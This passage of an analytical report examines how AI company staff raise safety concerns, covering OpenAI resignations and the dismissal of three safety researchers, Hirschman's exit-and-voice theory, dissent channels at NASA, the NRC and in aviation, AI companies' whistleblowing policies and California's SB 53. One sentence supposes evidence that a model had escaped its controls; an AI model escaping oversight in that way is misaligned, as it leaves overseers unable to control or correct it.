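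OpenAI has long defended gradual release by arguing that it exposes problems while the stakes are still fairly low. Keeping models secret until they seemed perfect could be worse, because society would then face a far more powerful system without any experience of weaker ones. This is a good argument for releasing a weak model, but it becomes less convincing with each generation, and it does not explain why the company would need to release models so quickly.

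In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

OpenAI responded to Robinson's essay by saying that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. A week later, he told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). His public criticism is about how the company works and does not include a probability of disaster.

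### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Two days before Robinson's essay, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Kanchwala (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

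*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI's statement did not identify the information. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure.

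Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, objected that the company had disclosed too little. He agreed that safety researchers should not be free to reveal any technical secret they like, but thought the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging such a severe response, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Achiam is right about this. Sending out the design of an unreleased model could help a hostile government steal it, the danger Aschenbrenner had warned about, while evidence that a model had escaped its controls could help outsiders prevent an accident. A fair judgment would also require the researchers' own account and knowing whether they had first tried to raise a concern inside the company. Until those facts are public, the case is not evidence that OpenAI punished dissent or that its procedures work well.

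The dismissals could still discourage other staff from consulting outside experts. An OpenAI employee who wants an outside opinion on a danger can't tell from the company's statement which information they could be fired for sharing. The safest response is to share nothing, not even information the company might have allowed.

### What the disclosures have in common

The table sorts these cases by the main thing each one revealed.

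| Case | Raised inside the company first? | What it mainly revealed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Yes, by executives and one employee | Skipped approvals and poor information for directors |
| Jan Leike, 2024 | Yes | An apparently broken promise of resources |
| OpenAI's exit contracts, 2024 | Unclear | A ban on criticism |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | Yes, to the chief executive | A disagreement over strategy |
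| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Yes, to some directors | Weak security, by his account |
| Mrinank Sharma, 2026 | Unclear | Pressure on the company's values |
| Joe Benton, 2026 | Unclear | A disagreement over strategy and secrecy |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Unclear | A disagreement over strategy |
| David Robinson, 2026 | Unclear | A disagreement over launch pace and culture |
| Three OpenAI researchers, 2026 | Unclear | Nothing public about the information itself |

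None of the ten cases clearly involves a suppressed risk estimate. Only Kokotajlo gave a probability of his own, 70%, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's leaders hid it or were unaware of his view. Benton cited a figure of more than 10%, but it was Hubinger's and already public.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for human-level AI, made a similar point when he left in October 2024, a departure Meyer (2024) covered in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for such AI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. If he was right, he was telling the public something the leaders already believed.

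AI companies may suppress estimates without the public finding out. An employee whose manager buried a written probability might stay in the job, or leave without mentioning it. Confidentiality also limits what both sides can prove. Former employees usually can't publish the documents behind their claims, and a company may not be able to rebut them without exposing its own secrets or an employee's record. The Sutskever memo became public about two years after he wrote it, and only because of a lawsuit.

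Like other outspoken staff, people who resign in protest are probably more worried than their colleagues, and they are better able to afford a loss of income. Some have left over copyright or advertising. After Robinson's resignation, some online commenters demanded that departing employees disclose how much stock they had sold, on the theory that people act on their conscience once they are rich. Disclosure would help readers judge motives, but the theory does not fit Kokotajlo or Coxon, who both risked or gave up money.

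Most employees stay, and that is also hard to interpret. Ten public resignations from a company of 5,000 people would be 0.2% of its staff. The others might think the risk is low, or they might think it is high and believe they can reduce it. Coxon told Time, in a passage that Bengio later quoted, that some of his colleagues had accepted that the race would happen and just tried to make their own work safe, even though they thought there was "a decent chance the whole thing just spirals out of control".

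### Does leaving inform leaders or remove the dissenters?

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A member of a failing organization can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. When members leave, leaders learn that something is wrong, though often not what. Leaders learn more from complaints, but they can ignore them. Hirschman worried most that the people who care most about quality, who would also have complained most effectively, tend to leave first.

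OpenAI's history partly supports that worry. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024, Kokotajlo believed resignations had badly depleted the company's researchers on the safety of human-level AI. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, was among those who had left. Schulman and Leike both moved to Anthropic, so they stayed in the industry, but OpenAI's leaders no longer heard their concerns every day.

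Even a few departures can make it less likely that someone at a launch meeting will object. Suppose one employee in ten is willing to oppose a dangerous launch. A meeting of ten randomly chosen employees has a 65% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If half of the employees willing to object quit and the company replaces them with people who would stay silent, the chance drops to 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Leaders would hear fewer objections and could easily think the risk had fallen.

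Resignations seem to work best when they expose a specific problem the company can fix. OpenAI changed its exit contracts within days because the documents were public and the terms were hard to defend. The warnings about the AI race have reached a large audience but have had no comparable result, since leaders who already say the race is dangerous learn little from hearing it again.

People who leave can still have influence. Benton left to examine the companies from outside, and Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, joined its board five years later. Employees can also speak publicly without leaving, as Hubinger and Samuel Marks did when they backed Coxon while still working at Anthropic.

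Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, has made the best-known case for leaving. In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), he argued that safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that each company must win the race because its rivals are worse. As a warning, he wrote that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and that he suspected others were doing the same.

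Bengio admits that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI, and his letter says that it needs people like his readers. LawZero would therefore benefit if they took his advice, though that does not make his argument wrong.

The usual argument for staying is that someone less careful would take the job. Benton reported that many safety researchers at the companies feel trapped by it. The argument is strongest for people who can block or delay a release. For others, its strength depends on how good the replacement would be. If a replacement would do 80% as much for safety, staying adds only 20%. The same reasoning weakens the case for leaving, since a replacement would also do most of the work that makes the models more powerful.

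Hirschman saw a further reason why people stay in organizations that do public harm. A customer who stops buying a bad car no longer suffers from it, but a researcher who quits an AI company would still die in a catastrophe it caused. The worse things get, the more a person feels they must stay to prevent the worst. Hirschman thought this could keep officials in their posts long after they should have resigned in protest. Employees can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave, such as a release over the safety team's written objection, and telling their managers.

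A threat to leave is also far stronger when many employees make it together. A company can fairly easily replace one safety researcher who quits. But in November 2023, about nine in ten of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board fired the chief executive, and they got him reinstated in less than a week. Safety staff at an AI company have not yet made a similar threat to delay a model.

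## How well have formal dissent channels worked in spaceflight, nuclear power and aviation?

A dissent channel gives staff who can't get a warning past their own managers a formal route to someone above that line of management, so they don't have to choose between staying silent and resigning. Spaceflight, nuclear power and aviation have had such channels for decades, with mixed results. The channels can put an objection on record, but it is much more likely to change a decision if the objector has independent authority and the organization has a safe alternative.

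### Columbia and the missing photographs

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam up to 27 inches long broke off the fuel tank. It hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a NASA case study (2013). Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but couldn't tell whether it had damaged the wing. Some of them wanted the Defense Department to photograph Columbia in orbit.

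Engineers and managers made three separate requests for pictures. The accident investigation board also counted at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to a passage of its report carried by Spaceflight Now. One of the requests came from Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the strike, but he emailed it to a manager in his own engineering department who had no power to order the pictures.

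Two other managers contacted the Defense Department informally. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard about this and tried to find out who needed the pictures, but she did not ask the team assessing the damage. She couldn't identify anyone, so she told the department's liaison, "I don't think we need to pursue this," according to Aerospace America.

Rocha drafted a second email in which he called the refusal wrong and almost irresponsible, and reminded readers of NASA's safety posters. He never sent it, and later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Columbia broke apart during reentry on February 1, killing all seven people aboard.

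The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that the engineers had to prove the wing was dangerously damaged before they could get the pictures that would show whether it was. NASA had reversed the normal burden of proof, as it had on the night before the Challenger launch. The board criticized both managers and engineers, calling their attitudes and decisions "clearly overconfident and often bureaucratic in nature."

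A request for information should face a much lower standard than a request to stop a mission. If there was a 2% chance of fatal damage, and a 25% chance that NASA could rescue the crew once it knew, the pictures offered a 0.5% chance of saving seven lives. Taking them required little more than pointing a satellite or telescope at the Shuttle. Even someone who believed the crew was probably safe could have thought this worthwhile.

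Furniss reported that Harold Gehman, the board's chairman, told Congress that nobody knew whether pictures would have changed the outcome. NASA later concluded in a study for the board that a rescue by another Shuttle, Atlantis, would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

### What NASA built in response

The board wanted engineers whose budget did not depend on the Shuttle program to have power over technical requirements. NASA responded by creating technical authorities, officials who have this power and whom it funds and manages separately from the project. They cover engineering, safety, and health and medicine. A project manager still makes the decisions, but when a decision puts people at risk, the technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable and the people taking the risk must consent to it.

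NASA also wrote a formal dissent process, which any member of a project team can use:

1. A team member who disagrees with a decision either supports it anyway or declares a formal dissent.
2. The two sides write up the dispute together. They list the facts they agree on, their reasons for disagreeing and what each side recommends.
3. They present it to the next level of management and notify the level above that.
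4. The manager at that level decides and gives the dissenter a written answer, which goes into the project's records.
5. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal, if necessary all the way to NASA's administrator.

The joint write-up is probably the most useful step. It shows the manager whether the two sides dispute the size of the risk or only whether to accept it. The dissenter also has to approve the wording, so nobody can quietly soften the objection before it reaches the manager.

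The third reform was the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which opened in 2003. It does its own tests and analysis with money from headquarters, and anyone at NASA can ask it to look at a problem. If the center had existed during the mission, Rocha could have taken his question there without first persuading its managers.

The Shuttle's return to flight was an early test. An independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 recommendations for resuming flights, according to BTW Media. On the first flight, in July 2005, another large piece of foam came off the tank but missed the Shuttle. In June 2006, before the next flight, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both voted against launching because foam could still break off.

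Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, heard the two officials' objections and approved the launch. They still thought the risk to the Shuttle was too high, but they did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged it. Griffin accepted the risk to the Shuttle to keep the program on schedule. Discovery flew safely, though one safe flight is little evidence of how large the risk was. Unlike the administrators before the two Shuttle accidents, Griffin knew who objected and why.

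### Starliner's summer in orbit

A much harder test came in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the crew could not fully control the capsule's movement. Mission controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts should come home in it.

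An investigation team that NASA appointed in February 2025 interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. NASA published the team's 312-page report on February 19, 2026, and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, a mishap without a death can fall into this category if it involves an unexpected loss of controlled flight or more than $2 million in damage.

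Michael Roberto, a management scholar who had studied the Columbia accident, saw many of the same problems in the Starliner failure (*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, 2026). Leaders at Boeing and in NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which managed the contract, kept signaling that they accepted the risk and were ready to undock, which many staff thought was premature. NASA's technical authorities felt that these leaders undervalued or ignored their input. One interviewee recalled people saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

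Some interviewees traced this attitude to the Shuttle, on which several of the leaders had worked. The crew of a damaged Shuttle often had no other way home, so managers learned to look for reasons to accept the risk of returning. If the interviewees were right, the leaders brought this habit to Starliner, where it no longer made sense because the crew could wait at the station for another capsule.

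NASA teams outside the crew program also felt shut out of critical decisions, while the program felt overwhelmed by outside input, according to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026). The Space Review reports that the mission's managers published no agendas, so people felt they had to attend every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return. Exclusion from meetings was apparently only part of the problem, since staff could attend all of them and still have little influence.

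Access to data was another problem, because an engineer can't write a convincing dissent about thruster data that someone else controls. Compliance Podcast Network's *The Starliner, Culture and Compliance* describes interviewees who suspected others of filtering the data. It also says that some people were told their questions were "too detailed" or "out of scope", and that nobody had a system for making sure those questions were answered.

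By the time of the Starliner dispute, NASA had had a written dissent process for well over a decade. Yet The Independent's *Spacecraft that left astronauts stranded in space was one of Nasa’s worst* quotes an official who told investigators that there "wasn't a clear path for conflict resolution between the teams." This is probably because the process assumes a single chain of command. The dispute involved the crew program, the space station program and Boeing, and their roles overlapped. A dissenter who doesn't know who is making the decision can't easily appeal to that person's boss.

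### Pressure that reached beyond the project

In the five years before the flight, Starliner spent 41 months, about two-thirds of the time, within six months of a scheduled launch date. NASA administrator Jared Isaacman wrote that more than 30 scheduled launch attempts had created schedule pressure and "decision fatigue" (*Message from Jared Isaacman*). He added that witnesses routinely believed the crew program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

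Investigators also blamed NASA's wish to have two companies that could carry astronauts, which sometimes overrode technical concerns, according to Aerospace America. This was a goal of the whole agency, not just one project. Separate funding protects a technical authority from budget pressure from a project manager, but much less from a goal that the authority's own superiors share.

The contract had weakened the position of NASA's engineers years earlier. Under its terms, NASA teams could not give feedback during key design phases or insist that Boeing resolve the feedback they did submit, according to a passage of the report that Zimmerman quotes in *NASA on Starliner*. Zimmerman, who writes about the space industry, blames Boeing rather than the contract, pointing out that SpaceX had the same freedom and built a capsule that works. Both views may be right. A hands-off contract does little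 harm when the contractor does good work, but it makes it harder for NASA's engineers to find out whether the work is good.

### Did the dissenters win?

Starliner came back empty in September 2024, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX Dragon capsule the following March. The people who opposed flying the crew home on Starliner got the outcome they wanted, but the formal dissent process does not seem to have produced that result. Investigators wrote that "governance intervention" was necessary to get more data analyzed before the final decision. Discussions also improved after Boeing changed some of its key people.

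The NASA Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts who watched the process, initially praised it. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) concluded that the technical authorities had an "appropriate voice" and that NASA had demanded proof that Starliner's return was safe. But some people interviewed for the investigation said that NASA's staff instead had to show Starliner was unsafe.

By December 2025 the panel was much more critical. Panel member Charlie Precourt said NASA should have ruled out a crewed return on Starliner unless engineers could ensure that the thrusters wouldn't fail again. Many people involved had instead believed their job was to prove Starliner safe for the crew (Clark (2025), in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*).

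The panel had attended the flight readiness reviews and dealt closely with senior leaders, while the investigators also interviewed line engineers. As in the hospital surveys, people nearer the top may have had a more favorable view. The earlier report may also describe the later weeks of the mission, when the discussions had improved. Either way, an overseer who mostly sees the final meetings can miss that people did not speak up in the earlier ones.

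The Dragon capsule may have mattered more than any procedure. After about two months of work, NASA still could not quantify the risk of more thruster failures. Suppose a pessimist thought the chance of losing the crew on Starliner was equally likely to be 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000. The overall risk would be about 2.6%. An optimist who gave the 1-in-20 figure only a 10% chance of being right would get about 0.6%. If the risk on Dragon was 1 in 300, or 0.33%, both should choose Dragon, even if they still disagreed about Starliner.

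Without Dragon, the same people would have had to decide whose estimate was better, and the managers who wanted to use Starliner would have had a much stronger case. A company that wants dissent to affect its decisions should therefore keep a workable alternative available, so that objectors have another option to recommend.

The safety panel thought Starliner's return confirmed NASA's decision, because another thruster failed on the way down. That thruster was in the crew module, whereas the dispute was about the thrusters in the service module. The failure shows that Starliner was riskier than people knew. But the capsule landed safely, so the failure is only limited evidence that the dissenters had estimated the original danger correctly.

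### The mishap that nobody declared

NASA could have avoided some of the confusion by declaring a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" soon after Starliner docked. Clark reports that this would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation and ensured that people outside the program carried it out. Instead, the Commercial Crew Program initially investigated itself. Isaacman wrote that concern for Starliner's reputation influenced the decision not to declare a mishap, even though the costs were a hundred times the threshold for one.

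Any channel that opens only when a leader decides that an event is bad enough has a serious weakness, because the leaders who are most optimistic about the risk are the least likely to open it. According to a February 2026 NASA announcement, the panel's 2025 annual report recommended that the agency require a timely declaration. A loss of control near a space station could trigger a declaration automatically, whatever anyone thinks of the program.

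Independent review can still slow a program down. In June 2026, NASA and Boeing had not set a date for Starliner's next flight, an uncrewed mission that could be up to a year away (Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026)).

### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The NRC has a more formal system, although its staff regulate reactors and don't run them. Staff can file a non-concurrence on a draft the agency is still reviewing, or a differing professional opinion (DPO) against a position it has already adopted. Someone unhappy with the answer to a non-concurrence can then file a DPO, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin’ at the NRC*.

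Under the agency's long-standing procedure, reissued in a directive (NRC, 2023), an employee submits the disagreement in writing. Managers appoint a small panel of people who had no part in the original decision, and the employee can suggest members. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides in writing. The employee can then appeal to the head of the agency's staff or, in some cases, to the Commission.

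Few people use the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) process. Staff filed 28 DPOs between 2004 and late 2014, and the agency issued 24 decisions (NRC, 2014). In an agency-wide survey, 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to use the process, a figure the agency found encouraging. The agency had roughly 3,800 employees, so 15% was about 570 people, around 200 times as many as filed a DPO in a typical year. Most of them probably had nothing to file, but even a few who kept a concern to themselves would matter when staff file only about three DPOs a year.

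A count of decisions also doesn't show how often dissenters changed anything. Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a DPO in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its operator showed that important equipment could withstand the earthquakes nearby faults might cause. A panel disagreed with him, and the head of the agency's staff rejected his appeal in September 2014. Peck got a reasoned answer from people who had studied his argument, which is far more than Rocha got, but it took more than a year, and the plant kept running throughout.

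Evidence about retaliation is thin. The NRC told Congress that it had no confirmed cases in fiscal year 2025 of supervisors violating its standards for protecting whistleblowers. But confirmed violations are a poor measure of fear, because employees who expect retaliation may never file a differing professional opinion, and those who get duller assignments after filing may never be able to prove why.

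### Faster answers in 2026

In March 2026 the NRC sharply shortened both procedures. Congress had told it in the ADVANCE Act to keep the effect of a dissent on decisions and schedules in proportion to its importance for safety, and a presidential order had demanded faster licensing. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) gives the old and new times:

| Procedure | Before, in business days | New target, in business days |
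|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 (typical time) | 11–15 |
| Differing professional opinion | 135 (target, not always met) | 11–21 |

Staff used the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, compared with thousands of agency decisions. Mike King, the head of the agency's staff, said many of the disputes were not very significant for safety and that nobody should spend years on an unimportant one.

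An answer after 135 business days, or about six months, is useless to someone who objects to a decision that takes effect next week. In two trials of the agency's new non-concurrence process, reviewers took an average of 7.5 days. The agency will also free reviewers from other work while they handle a case, which should speed up their answers without making them worse.

The greater risk comes from a new screening tool that ranks each dissent by its importance for safety and gives more resources to those ranked higher. Dissenters often disagree with the NRC about how important an issue is for safety. If officials believe that a fault has a 1 in a million chance of causing an accident and an engineer believes it is 1 in 1,000, the screener's choice between those numbers may decide the case before the review starts. The NRC could reduce this risk by ranking each case on the dissenter's estimate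 unless reviewers can show that it is wrong.

Two trials are also very little evidence, and both involved drafts. Overturning a position the agency has already adopted may require new calculations, and a panel with only 21 days will be tempted to rely on the old ones.

### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation has a channel that people use far more often. It grew out of a crash near Washington in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

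The FAA set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, and it still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA money. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it. NASA's analysts read the reports, remove anything that identifies the sender and publish many of them in a searchable database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, the analysts alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

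People who report also get limited immunity. If they broke a rule unintentionally and file within ten days, the FAA may still find that they broke it but will generally not fine them or suspend their license. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. People have filed more than two million reports since 1976, and recently about 100,000 a year.

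This system suits hazards that recur. Suppose a confusing chart misleads one crew in 10,000, and 1,000 flights a day use it. About 36 crews a year will make the mistake. Even if only one in five reports it, analysts will receive about seven similar reports a year and can ask for a better chart. They don't need to know who was right in any cockpit, and nobody has to challenge a superior.

A launch dispute differs because it happens once, needs an answer within days, and involves details that would identify the sender to anyone on the project. The FAA's immunity doesn't protect pilots from their employers, and the reporting system doesn't require anyone to answer the person who reported. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, and four months before the second, one captain used the system to call the plane's flight manual "almost criminally insufficient".

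Employees may trust a company's own channel less than one run by an outside body. The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report* on Boeing found that employees, including some authorized to act for the FAA, doubted whether the company's safety reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

### Do companies with more internal reports do better?

The largest study of internal reporting covers ordinary corporate hotlines. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies whose employees used the systems more often went on to face fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in total.

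*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reported that a company whose use of internal whistleblowing was one standard deviation above average had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over three years than a company with average use, and paid about 20% less in settlements.

A quiet hotline is not necessarily a sign of a healthy company. According to NAVEX Global (2018), the vendor that supplied the data, the researchers met compliance officers whose executives had set a goal of zero reports. NAVEX points out that a company can easily reach that goal by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

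However, the study can't show that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Companies with more reports were also older and more profitable. Good managers may both encourage complaints and break fewer laws, so companies with more reports could face fewer lawsuits even if nobody read the reports. The researchers adjusted for some differences between companies, but they could not randomly assign some companies to have more active hotlines.

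The results are even weaker evidence about catastrophes. Most of the reports concerned theft, harassment, financial manipulation and similar problems, which happen often enough to count. An employee who reports a theft is describing something that has already happened, while an engineer who puts the chance of an explosion at 1 in 200 is asking managers to act on something that probably won't happen. Hotline staff may not know how to investigate the engineer's warning.

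### Which features help

No one has tested these features separately, so the evidence for each comes from comparing a few very different systems.

| | NASA formal dissent | NRC differing opinions | Aviation reporting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent budget and career | Only for technical authorities | No, but the panel is separate from the original decision | Yes, NASA collects the reports |
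| Written answer required | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline | No fixed number of days | 11–21 business days (target) | No |
| Access above the project | Yes, up to the administrator | Yes, by appeal | No, it goes outside the employer |
| Main protection | Rules against retaliation | Rules against retaliation | Removal of names and limited immunity |

Protection from retaliation is necessary, but Starliner suggests it is far from enough. The safety panel wrote in January 2025 that open retaliation for raising a safety concern at NASA was "exceedingly unlikely". If the panel was right, the people who asked "Why bother?" were mostly discouraged because they thought speaking up would change nothing. Requiring a written answer does more to reduce that discouragement than protection from retaliation does.

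Independence helps most when it comes with authority. In 2003 Rocha could only ask other people to request the pictures. In 2006 the chief engineer and head of safety had votes at the launch review, and nobody could record their agreement without asking them. Neither their budget nor their next promotion depended on the Shuttle program. Most engineers have neither this authority nor this independence, so their best chance is often to persuade someone who has both.

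Being able to appeal to someone above the project is useful only if everyone knows who is in charge. NASA's process allowed appeals to the administrator throughout the Starliner mission, but Isaacman found that senior leaders had not been involved enough to refocus the teams on safety. An organization can fix this before a mission starts by naming the person who will decide each major question and the person who will hear an appeal.

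The right deadline depends on the decision. Thiokol's engineers had one evening to make their case, and the NRC's old target gave reviewers six months. A rule that worked for both would postpone the disputed action, such as a launch, until the dissenter had an answer, and require that answer within a set number of days. Managers couldn't win just by waiting, and the deadline would limit how long one objection could hold up a project.

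## What reporting channels do AI company staff have now?

Staff at the leading AI companies can take a safety concern to a manager, a hotline, a regulator and sometimes a director. Most of these channels are better suited to reporting a broken rule than a disagreement about risk. Suppose a researcher thinks a planned release has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the company's leaders put it at 0.01%, and nobody has broken a law or a company policy. The researcher can find people who will accept the 2% estimate, but few of them can stop the release.

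### Managers and safety teams

Most concerns start in ordinary meetings. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) encourages staff to discuss AI safety this way because such concerns often take a lot of context to evaluate. A manager can hold back their own team's work but usually can't hold back a whole model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject.

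Anthropic collects disagreement more regularly. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets its rules for managing catastrophic risk, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, and the company asks for internal criticism of the methods and evidence. That criticism goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead.

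This process comes close to what a researcher with a 2% estimate needs, because it puts criticism in front of the people who decide. But Anthropic doesn't write a Risk Report for every release. It publishes a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, and the policy doesn't require the same internal criticism of that analysis.

At many other companies, outsiders can't tell who makes the final decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the published safety rules of 12 companies and found it unclear who could make or veto major decisions. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive dedicated to risk, Microsoft scored 25%, and the median company scored zero. The ratings cover only what companies had published, so a low-scoring company may have such an executive and not mention it.

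### Company hotlines

OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, takes anonymous reports, and the company's Compliance team can exchange messages with the sender without learning who they are. The next steps depend on the type of report.

If an employee reports misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of a safety policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people, and the employee normally gets an update within 30 days.

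If an OpenAI employee reports an "AI Safety Concern", Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance can send the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people are already dealing with it. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review ends but sets no deadline.

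Anthropic's published channel is narrower, covering only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report these, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't work for that officer. The company promises to investigate promptly and to update its board every quarter. In February 2026 it added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. It handles other misconduct under separate policies that it had not published by the end of 2025, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI staff and campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

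Google DeepMind and Meta had not published whistleblowing policies for their AI staff by January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). DeepMind's staff can use its parent companies' general reporting channels. Google directs employees who suspect a violation of its rules to their manager, human resources, its ethics office or the Alphabet Helpline. The Helpline accepts anonymous reports, but Alphabet warns that it can't contact anonymous senders, so they have to check back for questions.

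Meta and Microsoft are listed on US stock exchanges, so federal law requires them to let employees report accounting concerns anonymously, but that doesn't help someone who thinks a model is dangerous. For its December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the AI news publication Transformer asked Meta and Alphabet about publishing an AI whistleblowing policy, and neither answered.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
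|---|---|---|---|
| What the published channel covers | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Suspected violations of Google's rules or the law |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who receives them | Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Alphabet Helpline |
| Ban on retaliation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regular public usage figures in AIWI's reviews | No | No | No |

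AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's. It judged that a January 2026 revision had at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, but found no appeal process. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, such as how quickly they investigate and how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation. Those scores came before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its own. The NRC has at least published how many differing opinions its staff filed, so outsiders could see how rarely staff used the process.

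Internal reporting can also be risky. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, as had 95% of those in its documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as those who didn't ((95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25)). This comparison is rough because the groups differ. Part of the difference is unsurprising, since an employer may never learn who went straight to a regulator.

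A company's own promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable either. AIWI notes that internal policies generally create legal rights only if they do so explicitly, and most US technology workers' contracts let the company dismiss them at will.

### Boards and trustees

OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This makes the committee the most powerful body at OpenAI that staff could warn, but the reporting policy gives them no direct way to do so. Compliance decides whether to pass a concern on to the committee.

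At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's directors, normally receive a Risk Report and the internal criticism of it only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models, the board and the trust must both approve the report too.

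The trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but can't block a release.

Google's employees can report misconduct by the company's most senior executives to the audit committee of Alphabet's board, but an executive who sincerely believes that a model is safe has not committed misconduct.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature passed SB 53 in 2025, and its protections have applied since January 2026. The law bars developers of the most advanced AI models from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee doesn't have to show that anyone broke a law.

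A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The AI model must also contribute in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
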